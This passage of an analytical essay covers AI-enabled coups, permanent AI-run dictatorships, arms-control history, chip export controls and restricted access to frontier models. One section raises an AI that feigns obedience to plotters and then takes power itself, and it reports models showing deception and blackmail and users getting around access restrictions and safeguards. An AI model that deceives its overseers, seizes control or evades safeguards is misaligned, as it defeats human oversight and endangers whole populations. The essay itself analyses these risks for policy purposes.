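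Forethought doesn't sell AI models, but Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while working for Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky led when he first warned about AI as an accelerator. Their agreement with him about the general danger is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be.

Amodei's ranking doesn't list military officers separately, although they have led many coups. Singh found that senior commanders succeed more often than junior ones, because they can more easily make the outcome look already decided. But coups are most common in poorer countries with weak, partly democratic governments. They are rare in long-established democracies and in well-organised autocracies such as China, the two kinds of country where the leading AI companies are based. Forethought would reply that this record depends on soldiers' loyalty, which AI could make irrelevant.

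In a democracy with frontier AI, an elected leader seems to have the shortest path to seizing power, because such a leader already commands the army and can put legal pressure on the AI companies. Yoon's attempt shows that the head of a rich democracy may try to seize power even when the chances look poor.

### Would it last?

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), written before modern AI existed, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, might become permanent. Popular revolts did not bring down the worst of these governments in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. People, including officials, could also compare their own system with those of freer and richer countries.

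Caplan concluded that a stable totalitarian government would have to solve the problem of succession and get rid of foreign alternatives. He worried that technology could help with succession by extending leaders' lives or identifying disloyal people, and that a world government could eliminate foreign alternatives. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His guess depended heavily on competition between countries. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one.

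*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines lock-in, in which a political order becomes so secure that it can last indefinitely. It argues that AI could solve the problem of succession. A human successor may have different goals from the ruler, but a computer can store a detailed description of the ruler's goals and copy it without errors. Copies in distant places could survive a fire or a war. AI systems could run the police, army and economy. Other AI systems could compare them with the stored original and restart any that had changed.

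Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, and no outside opponent strong enough to interfere. They argue only that such lock-in is possible, without claiming that it is likely.

A ruler might not choose to leave machines in charge after death, because that means trusting them with no chance to correct a mistake, and many dictators would rather hand power to their children. An heir who could change the machines' instructions could also relax the regime, as Stalin's and Mao's successors did. But if machines already did all the work of ruling, an old ruler's illness would no longer cause supporters to desert. AI could therefore make it much safer for a dictator to grow old, even if it didn't make the regime permanent.

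Rivalry inside the group could end its rule sooner. In January 2022, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba led a coup in Burkina Faso, and eight months later other officers overthrew him. An AI-enabled coup could create similar distrust, because its leader might use AI to replace even close allies. Those allies might therefore demand that important orders require several people's approval. This would protect them from one another, but if they disagreed, one of them might seek public support. The rest of the population would have little influence unless the group split.

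Foreign opponents have sometimes removed dictators too. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, foreign powers removed 8 percent of the leaders with the smallest coalitions and none of those with the largest. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that even after the Cold War, other countries and companies were strong enough to check the United States. As long as that remains true, a coup in one country would not give its leaders control of the world.

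But competition between countries may do little to protect their citizens. Amodei warns that rival autocracies could keep one another in check and still repress their own people. Nuclear weapons might even protect such regimes from one another. Caplan's 0.1 percent applies only to a totalitarian world government, so it can't be used to estimate how long a dictatorship in one country might survive. Foreign examples might also matter less if the ruler no longer needed the work of the people who saw them.

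Errors are harder to eliminate than Finnveden and colleagues' argument may suggest. Perfect copying would preserve any mistake in the founders' instructions. Whatever fixed goals the founders chose, situations would also arise that they had not imagined, and someone or something would have to interpret how the goals applied. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting computer simulations of the founders' minds, but nobody can make such simulations. A bad interpretation could weaken the regime, or make it crueller without weakening it.

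To rule securely for a few decades, a dictator would need only enough strength to deter foreign enemies and AI that could do the work of police, soldiers and officials. A regime lasting thousands of years would have to solve every problem that threatened it, including ones nobody has met yet. The argument that AI could help a tyranny last for decades is therefore much stronger than the argument that it could make one permanent.

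### Whether the AI would obey, and who else would have it

All this assumes the AI would serve the people who used it. An AI capable of taking over a country for someone else might take it for itself, as Forethought acknowledges. Plotters would probably avoid an obviously disobedient AI, but one that only pretended to obey might help them take power and then remove them. Amodei reports that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour their developers did not want.

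A human coup would still be harmful despite this possibility, because the plotters might already have destroyed the courts, elections and independent armed forces that could have helped people resist the AI. The risk might deter a careful dictator, who would wait for more trustworthy AI, but someone who feared losing power or going to prison might take it.

Unreliable AI could also make a poor army. Maven's users mistook a school for a military base, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AI agents are less reliable than their abilities suggest. Robots used in a coup would face crowds, barricades and confused orders, and their owners could not openly rehearse for this. Copies of the same model might also fail in the same way at the same time, so opponents who found one weakness could stop thousands of machines.

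Robots are unreliable, but so are human armies, and some coups succeed anyway. A robot that sometimes misidentified people would be unsuitable for police work, but it might still be able to block the entrance to a parliament for a night. Scattered malfunctions would also harm a coup less than soldiers refusing orders together. Keeping power would be harder than taking it, because the robots would need fuel, repairs and spare parts for years. With today's robots, a ruler would still depend on people to provide this support. Unreliability therefore makes an AI-enabled coup much less likely now, but this protection will weaken as the technology improves.

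Exclusive access to good AI matters so much because the plotters' rivals could otherwise use it against them. Several companies with similar models could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and an opposition party with a good AI adviser could spot a legal trick before it worked. Forethought still sees a serious risk when several companies are equally capable, because the head of government might control the only robot army, which the opposition's AI advisers couldn't stop.

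Rival AI companies would also have to decide to resist. In Singh's account, military officers often join the side they expect to win. The heads of these companies might do the same if a president seemed certain to stay in power. Having several companies would protect a democracy better if each had reason to believe, before any crisis, that the others would also refuse to help.

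## Preparing before the technology exists

AI companies would have to agree to resist a coup before it began, and other defences against misuse take years to build. But people who start early have to guess what they are defending against.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky's biggest reservation about early work in 2016 was that transformative AI could well be more than 100 years away, and trying to reduce the risks of such a distant and unknown technology "could easily be futile".

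He also thought that paying people to think about misuse might do harm, because they would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could make bad regulation more likely. He thought the AI of the day posed few risks and did a lot of good, so regulating it would probably slow useful work or drive research underground or abroad.

He answered that fields and institutions take years to grow, so somebody has to support them before the need is obvious. He wanted experts to work out what governments, companies and researchers should do in different scenarios, and which early signs would show that a scenario was becoming more likely. They could start with nearer problems, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones. He thought exaggerated publicity had already made hasty laws a real danger. He was therefore interested in funding analysts who could credibly advise governments, even if their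 advice was to do nothing for the foreseeable future.

Toby Ord had described the same trade-off in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason to wait was what he called "nearsightedness": people see a threat less clearly the further away it is, so they are more likely to work on the wrong problem or on one that others would have solved anyway. He guessed that specific research done decades early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Recruiting and training people, however, could be worth ten times as much if done early, because one hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work.

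Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on building up people and resources, and doing more of the specific research after that. But he was assuming, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Many forecasters now expect much less time, so by his own reasoning more of the effort should already have moved to specific problems. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect how people divide up the work.

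### Leaving the problem to later AI

If AI will soon do most research, the case for waiting is stronger. Ten people working for ten years put in 100 researcher-years. A million AI systems, each as productive as one of those people, could do the same amount of work in under an hour.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases with the view that people should concentrate on making AI do what its developers intend and leave other problems to the AI. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, helps only until AI can do it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

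They think seizures of power are different, partly because the danger could come before AI is capable enough to help with it. A group might take over a country with AI of intermediate ability, and the more capable AI that came later would then work for that group.

Politics would also stay slow, even if research sped up. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years. Some sources of influence will disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. They would have to do so soon, because a strike would achieve little once AI could do their jobs.

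Early rules can also set precedents. In 2025, countries were still settling the norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space had by then been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years. But a bad rule might last just as long, so there is reason to be careful about making rules for technology that nobody understands yet.

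MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. They argue that much of it would have only minor downsides if it turned out to be unnecessary. This seems right for research and training, but Karnofsky's worries about regulation show that it isn't true of all preparation.

One way to limit the burden of preparing early is to agree on rules in advance but apply them only when they are needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, to mark the start of the period of rapid change. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is rising fast. It measures something slightly different, but its rise suggests there may be little time left to choose a trigger.

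### Sharing power before anyone has won

Rivals may also find it easier to agree before either knows who will win. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each would rather be sure of 20 percent of the world's power and resources than have a 20 percent chance of controlling all of them.

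This is true for anyone with diminishing returns, meaning that each extra bit of power or wealth matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that controlling everything is worth 1 and controlling a quarter is worth 0.5. (The square root is only an illustration, since nobody knows how governments value power.) The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the follower 20 percent. If they make a deal, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning; otherwise, the loser gets nothing.

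| | Value of racing for everything | Value of the agreed share | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.80 | 0.89 | 64% |
| Follower | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4% |

Both do better with the deal than by racing as long as the follower gets between 4 and 36 percent, so they have plenty of room to bargain.

Overconfidence could remove that room for a deal. If the leader thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would demand at least a 90 percent share. If the follower thought it had a 40 percent chance, it would demand at least 16 percent, and the two demands would total more than 100 percent. A deal would also be impossible with a government that valued only complete domination, since it would gain nothing from a share.

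A deal that both sides want may still collapse once the leader has won, because keeping everything is then worth 1 to the leader and honouring the agreement is worth only 0.89. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the leader would have no incentive to share at that point, and they say that making such commitments credible is "very challenging".

If the follower could keep racing, it would lose nothing by accepting an unreliable promise. But the leader would probably want it to stop in return, and the follower would then lose its own chance of winning. In this example, the follower should stop only if it thinks the leader is at least about 44 percent likely to keep the promise (0.20/0.45).

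The leader might keep a promise to share wealth, because AI could make it so rich that it would hardly miss a fifth of its income. Sharing power is harder, because a country with 80 percent of the world's military strength might be able to take the remaining 20 percent whenever it liked. The follower would therefore want something the leader could not easily take away, such as a secure nuclear arsenal or its own advanced AI.

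MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI itself could help, for instance if two countries built automated armies that verifiably obeyed a treaty between them. The countries would need to have and trust this technology before either was clearly winning.

The same argument applies within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government. Those who later expect to belong to such a group will have reason to change their minds. But a domestic agreement is easier to enforce than an international one, as long as the courts and police are still independent.

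### The failure to control the atomic bomb

Countries have tried to restrict weapons before using them on a large scale. The 1899 Hague Convention sought to ban projectiles that spread poison gas, but the armies of the First World War largely ignored it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes how the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons gained much more support because people had seen what chlorine gas did in the trenches. The major powers mostly refrained from using such weapons in the Second World War.

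The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before anyone had an atomic bomb. In 1944, he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but had only made the president suspect that he might be a security risk.

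After Hiroshima, international control became official American policy. In March 1946, a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. To guard against broken promises, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a monopoly if the agreement broke down.

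Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that each country punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

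Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because it had so many causes that removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Whichever side disclosed its secrets or disarmed first would have taken a risk that the other did not. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

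Many American officials also thought they could manage without an agreement because they expected their monopoly to last. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the monopoly ended.

This history partly supports MacAskill and Moorhouse, because by 1946 everyone knew who had the bomb, and the United States would not give it up on terms the Soviet Union could accept. But Bohr's experience and the Hague ban suggest that leaders have little reason to make sacrifices to control a weapon until people have seen what it can do. By then, they usually know who is ahead. The best time for an agreement may be a short period in between. AI might be in such a period now, since governments take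 it seriously and no country has yet used it to gain a decisive advantage.

An agreement on AI could be even harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are developing AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that nuclear tests are easier to detect than progress in AI. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe caution against relying too much on a single case.

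The early proposals had a lasting effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the authority that Oppenheimer's group wanted, and it still inspects nuclear sites. It grew out of Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales says that France, India and Pakistan received this help and later built nuclear weapons anyway.

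### Asilomar and the ban on biological weapons

Biologists had more success with a narrower problem. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The committee worried, among other things, that the experiments could create gut bacteria that cause cancer. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, finds that researchers universally observed the pause. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of its funding. Companies also followed the guidelines, though they were not required to.

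The scientists had good reasons to cooperate. They wanted to resume their experiments and feared the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows how well the guidelines would have worked against a real danger. Grace notes that the bacteria they designed not to survive outside a laboratory were hardier than they believed.

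The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is weak evidence that early action can prevent misuse. Its organisers deliberately excluded military uses, and they were dealing with experiments that people could already do. The resulting guidelines were meant to prevent accidents and wouldn't deter a government that wants a biological weapon.

The Asilomar meeting did set a lasting precedent. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a follow-up meeting 50 years later, explains that Asilomar encouraged people to equate safety with keeping organisms contained. Containment is little help with engineered crops, which farmers plant in open fields.

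Governments dealt with military uses separately, in the Biological Weapons Convention. They signed it in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The original British draft also banned research on them and allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

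The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the day it took effect and lied for decades to hide its weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress by the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg, says that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, months before they signed the treaty.

The United States may have made matters worse in the late 1960s by spreading false information implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas, who call this "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped making such weapons.

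Removing inspections probably made the treaty easier to sign but also made cheating much easier. Inspections might not have been enough either, because a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. AI has a similar problem, since the same chips and models can help design medicines or weapons. An early agreement on AI would therefore need a way to check what people are using the chips and models for, and negotiators might be tempted to leave that out to get a deal.

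### The record since 2016

Karnofsky's organisation followed its own advice by starting to build a field, but struggled with the part concerned with misuse. In 2017, Dewey said that he and his colleagues were "not really sure how to build this field", because no academic discipline already had people with the right mix of skills. He planned to judge progress partly by the field's growth, since nobody can rerun history to find out which efforts work. Growth is easier to measure than safety, but it doesn't show that the field is succeeding.

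The clearest results of the early funding are the researchers it supported and the work they produced. One early grant went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose Centre for the Governance of AI published Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research on AI-enabled coups while working for the funder. These links to the funding are direct, but they don't show that the research changed what any government or company did.

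The influence on laws and company policies is harder to establish. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's own account from 2025, Berger and Oehlsen list developments they consider valuable, including "if-then" policies, in which AI companies promise certain safeguards if their models develop certain dangerous capabilities, and SB 53, a Californian law on the safety practices of large AI developers. They say they funded some but not all of the listed work, and they don't estimate what would have happened without them.

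Companies and legislators had other reasons to act. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a public issue, and several heads of AI companies have said they worry about AI's risks. Early work may have supplied ideas and experts that were useful once people wanted them, as Karnofsky hoped. But a policy can resemble an earlier proposal without being caused by it, and a funder has an interest in believing that its grants mattered.

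There has been less progress in preparing for misuse by authoritarians, the kind Karnofsky mentioned first. Berger and Oehlsen list authoritarian control among the worst dangers, but the tests of AI models they describe are for deception, hacking and biological research. They mention no rules on surveillance or drones, which Karnofsky suggested as starting points. Meanwhile, Chinese police kept buying facial recognition, and armies began to use AI to choose targets.

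Early action may also have sped up AI itself. In 2017, the funder formed a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Dewey had high hopes for it. OpenAI later became one of the leading AI companies. The partnership may have made OpenAI safer, but the money may also have helped it grow faster. Dewey also praised research on training AI with human feedback, which OpenAI and its competitor DeepMind had done without funding from his organisation. That method later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use.

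The forecasts have a mixed record. Berger and Oehlsen write that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 felt like a very bold forecast in 2016 but now looks accurate or even conservative. No single outcome could prove such a forecast wrong, but later evidence has mostly pointed to earlier dates. Karnofsky was right to take short timelines seriously when many people did not.

His fear that warnings would lead to hasty regulation looks less accurate, at least in the United States. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen thought governments had many policies they "can and should" use immediately, and were worried about well-financed opposition to AI safety efforts. The field had also grown more slowly than the problem. They said AI safety still had a severe shortage of people after a decade of work, and compared it with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers.

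## Who should have access to the accelerator

In 2026, AI companies and the US government began deciding who could use each of the most capable AI models, but they had no agreed rules for doing so. Restricting access hinders terrorists and criminals, but it helps people who want to seize power.

Vetting users carefully can reduce the risk of mass murder, but it doesn't solve the problem of AI being used to seize power. Suppose one person in a million would use AI for mass murder. A model with a billion users would reach about a thousand such people, while a model limited to 200 vetted organisations might reach none. But those organisations would mostly be governments and large companies, which are best placed to take power.

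### When fear of destruction justifies central power

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how fear of destructive technology can become an argument for surveillance and world government. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or are mixed blessings. It might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

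Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists would eventually have discovered this, and no government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Even in his optimistic scenario, people destroy many cities and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

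His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. He describes that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
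- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means killing at least 15 percent of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, protecting civilization from most of the technologies it describes would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The system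 would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so he considers building it in advance without using it fully.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners.

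Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone else would be enough. That is very close to the outcome people worried about AI and power most want to avoid, and a government seeking it could honestly say it was preventing a catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for surveillance, but rejects even that claim.

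In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, find the dangerous ones before they are developed and direct research away from them. This could make very broad surveillance unnecessary, but it assumes that people can recognise a danger before they understand the science behind it.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives an example of a danger that people might not foresee. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to set the sands alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. Identifying such dangers in advance might also guide people who wanted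 to cause them. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates would-be destroyers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one such person or thousands. By the same reasoning, surveillance that doubled their number would raise the risk only slightly. The harm to the billions of people under surveillance seems a stronger objection to it.

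### Export controls on chips

Governments have so far preferred narrower measures, starting with controls on AI hardware. The United States already required licences to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies appeared free to rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

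A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to end this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and the rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

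National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that splitting work between linked data centres does not avoid the limit. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago, if it later uses them for restricted customers.

The rule mainly restrains Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware cited their loss of access to chips as one reason their lag behind American models could grow to nine months. But they can still rent chips below the limit, and the government will consider licences case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

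The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department's export control bureau used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority. It now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese customers has been illegal since 2023.

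In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to their adversaries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If that is right, keeping chips from a repressive government could prevent a disaster, but it would also give the democracies' own leaders enormous power over everyone else. Amodei would require members of the coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression, though the chip controls don't restrain the countries that impose them.

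Export controls on chips do little to stop terrorists, because a small group could run a model on far fewer than 750 chips. They also reduce American companies' sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. A country that expects to fall further behind also has more reason to sabotage its rival.

### Protecting models from theft

Chip controls matter less if someone steals a finished model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

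In January 2025, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would normally have approved exports to a list of allies and refused the rest. The licence requirement would not have stopped anyone from stealing weights. The US government never enforced the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

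Good security might prevent a model's weights from being stolen. Amodei proposes requiring developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards, hire people to try to break in, and work with the government against major attackers. Developers could also limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model takes up a terabyte and only a gigabyte a day can leave, copying it would take nearly three years. But OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day, or about 40 terabytes of text, so a company like that would have to limit each machine's output rather than the whole data centre's.

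Security restrains foreign spies and criminals, and it could stop an employee from secretly copying a model for someone plotting to seize power. It doesn't prevent misuse by executives or officials who have permission to use the model. Strict secrecy can even help them, because fewer colleagues will know what they are doing.

### Project Glasswing

A developer can also keep the weights private and choose who may use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for a public release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

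Anthropic itself chose the first users of its Mythos AI. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Most of the first partners were American companies, according to NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026).

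According to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, a small group in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and gained access to the model. This was less serious than stealing the model's weights would have been, because Anthropic could still shut the group out.

In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Independent security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

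Repairs took much longer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed only 75, or 14 percent. Many of these developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The number fixed was low partly because the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Companies fixing their own code were faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations that already have enough programmers to act on it.

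The period of restricted access would also be short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without good safeguards. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn does not show that the restriction failed, because many attackers used weaker models that anyone could download. But nobody can tell how many attacks the restriction prevented.

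### From the company's choice to the government's

Anthropic soon lost some of its control over who could use its models. In April, it proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. Officials cited security, but Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that some also worried the government would have too little computing power for its own use. The government was therefore helping to decide who else could use the model while competing with them for the computing power to run it. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's AI.

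On June 2, after weeks of discussions with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. The new organisations reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

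Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for selected users. Anthropic turned both off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model.

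The order gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outsiders could not judge the dispute without knowing the government's evidence.

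On June 26, the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again, and OpenAI gave one of its new models a limited release the same day, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Zafar (2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls around the end of the month without ever explaining them. But by mid-July, the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

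In three months, control over access had passed from one company to one government, which could favour its allies or leave its critics exposed to attack. There is no public evidence that the White House did either. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run such security projects. In October, it instead expanded its own programme, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

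### Sharing access more widely

Giving restricted access to organisations that can check one another is one way to keep it from becoming a monopoly. A legislature, the courts and opposition parties could use the same models as the head of government. Amodei suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would mainly restrain governments. Each additional user creates another opportunity for theft, but a few hundred vetted users are much easier to watch than the public.

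Sharing among countries is harder because the country where the developer is based can withdraw access. The June order cut off foreign users of the newest models within hours, including people in allied countries. A foreign hospital or bank that depends on an American model for its security might suddenly lose access. Governments that want dependable access have reason to develop their own models, but doing so is expensive and leaves more model weights to protect.

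Publishing a model's weights gives the widest access. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers, and no company or government can switch it off. This would help journalists and opposition groups in countries whose governments control the official AI services. It would also help criminals, who can often remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

Publishing an AI model offers limited protection against a powerful ruler, because it gives everyone AI of the same quality but not the same number of chips. If a government has 10,000 times as many chips as its opponents, it can run 10,000 copies for each one of theirs. When the task is finding software flaws or writing propaganda, a few good copies might still be enough for the opponents to defend themselves.

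Timing also matters, because developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. They could restrict access to a new model while others repair their software, then publish the weights once similar abilities are common. During the delay, however, outsiders cannot examine the model for themselves, and its first users have an advantage over everyone else.

### One project or several

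A country could also change how many organisations develop frontier AI. It might merge its leading companies into one national project, or join other countries in an international one.

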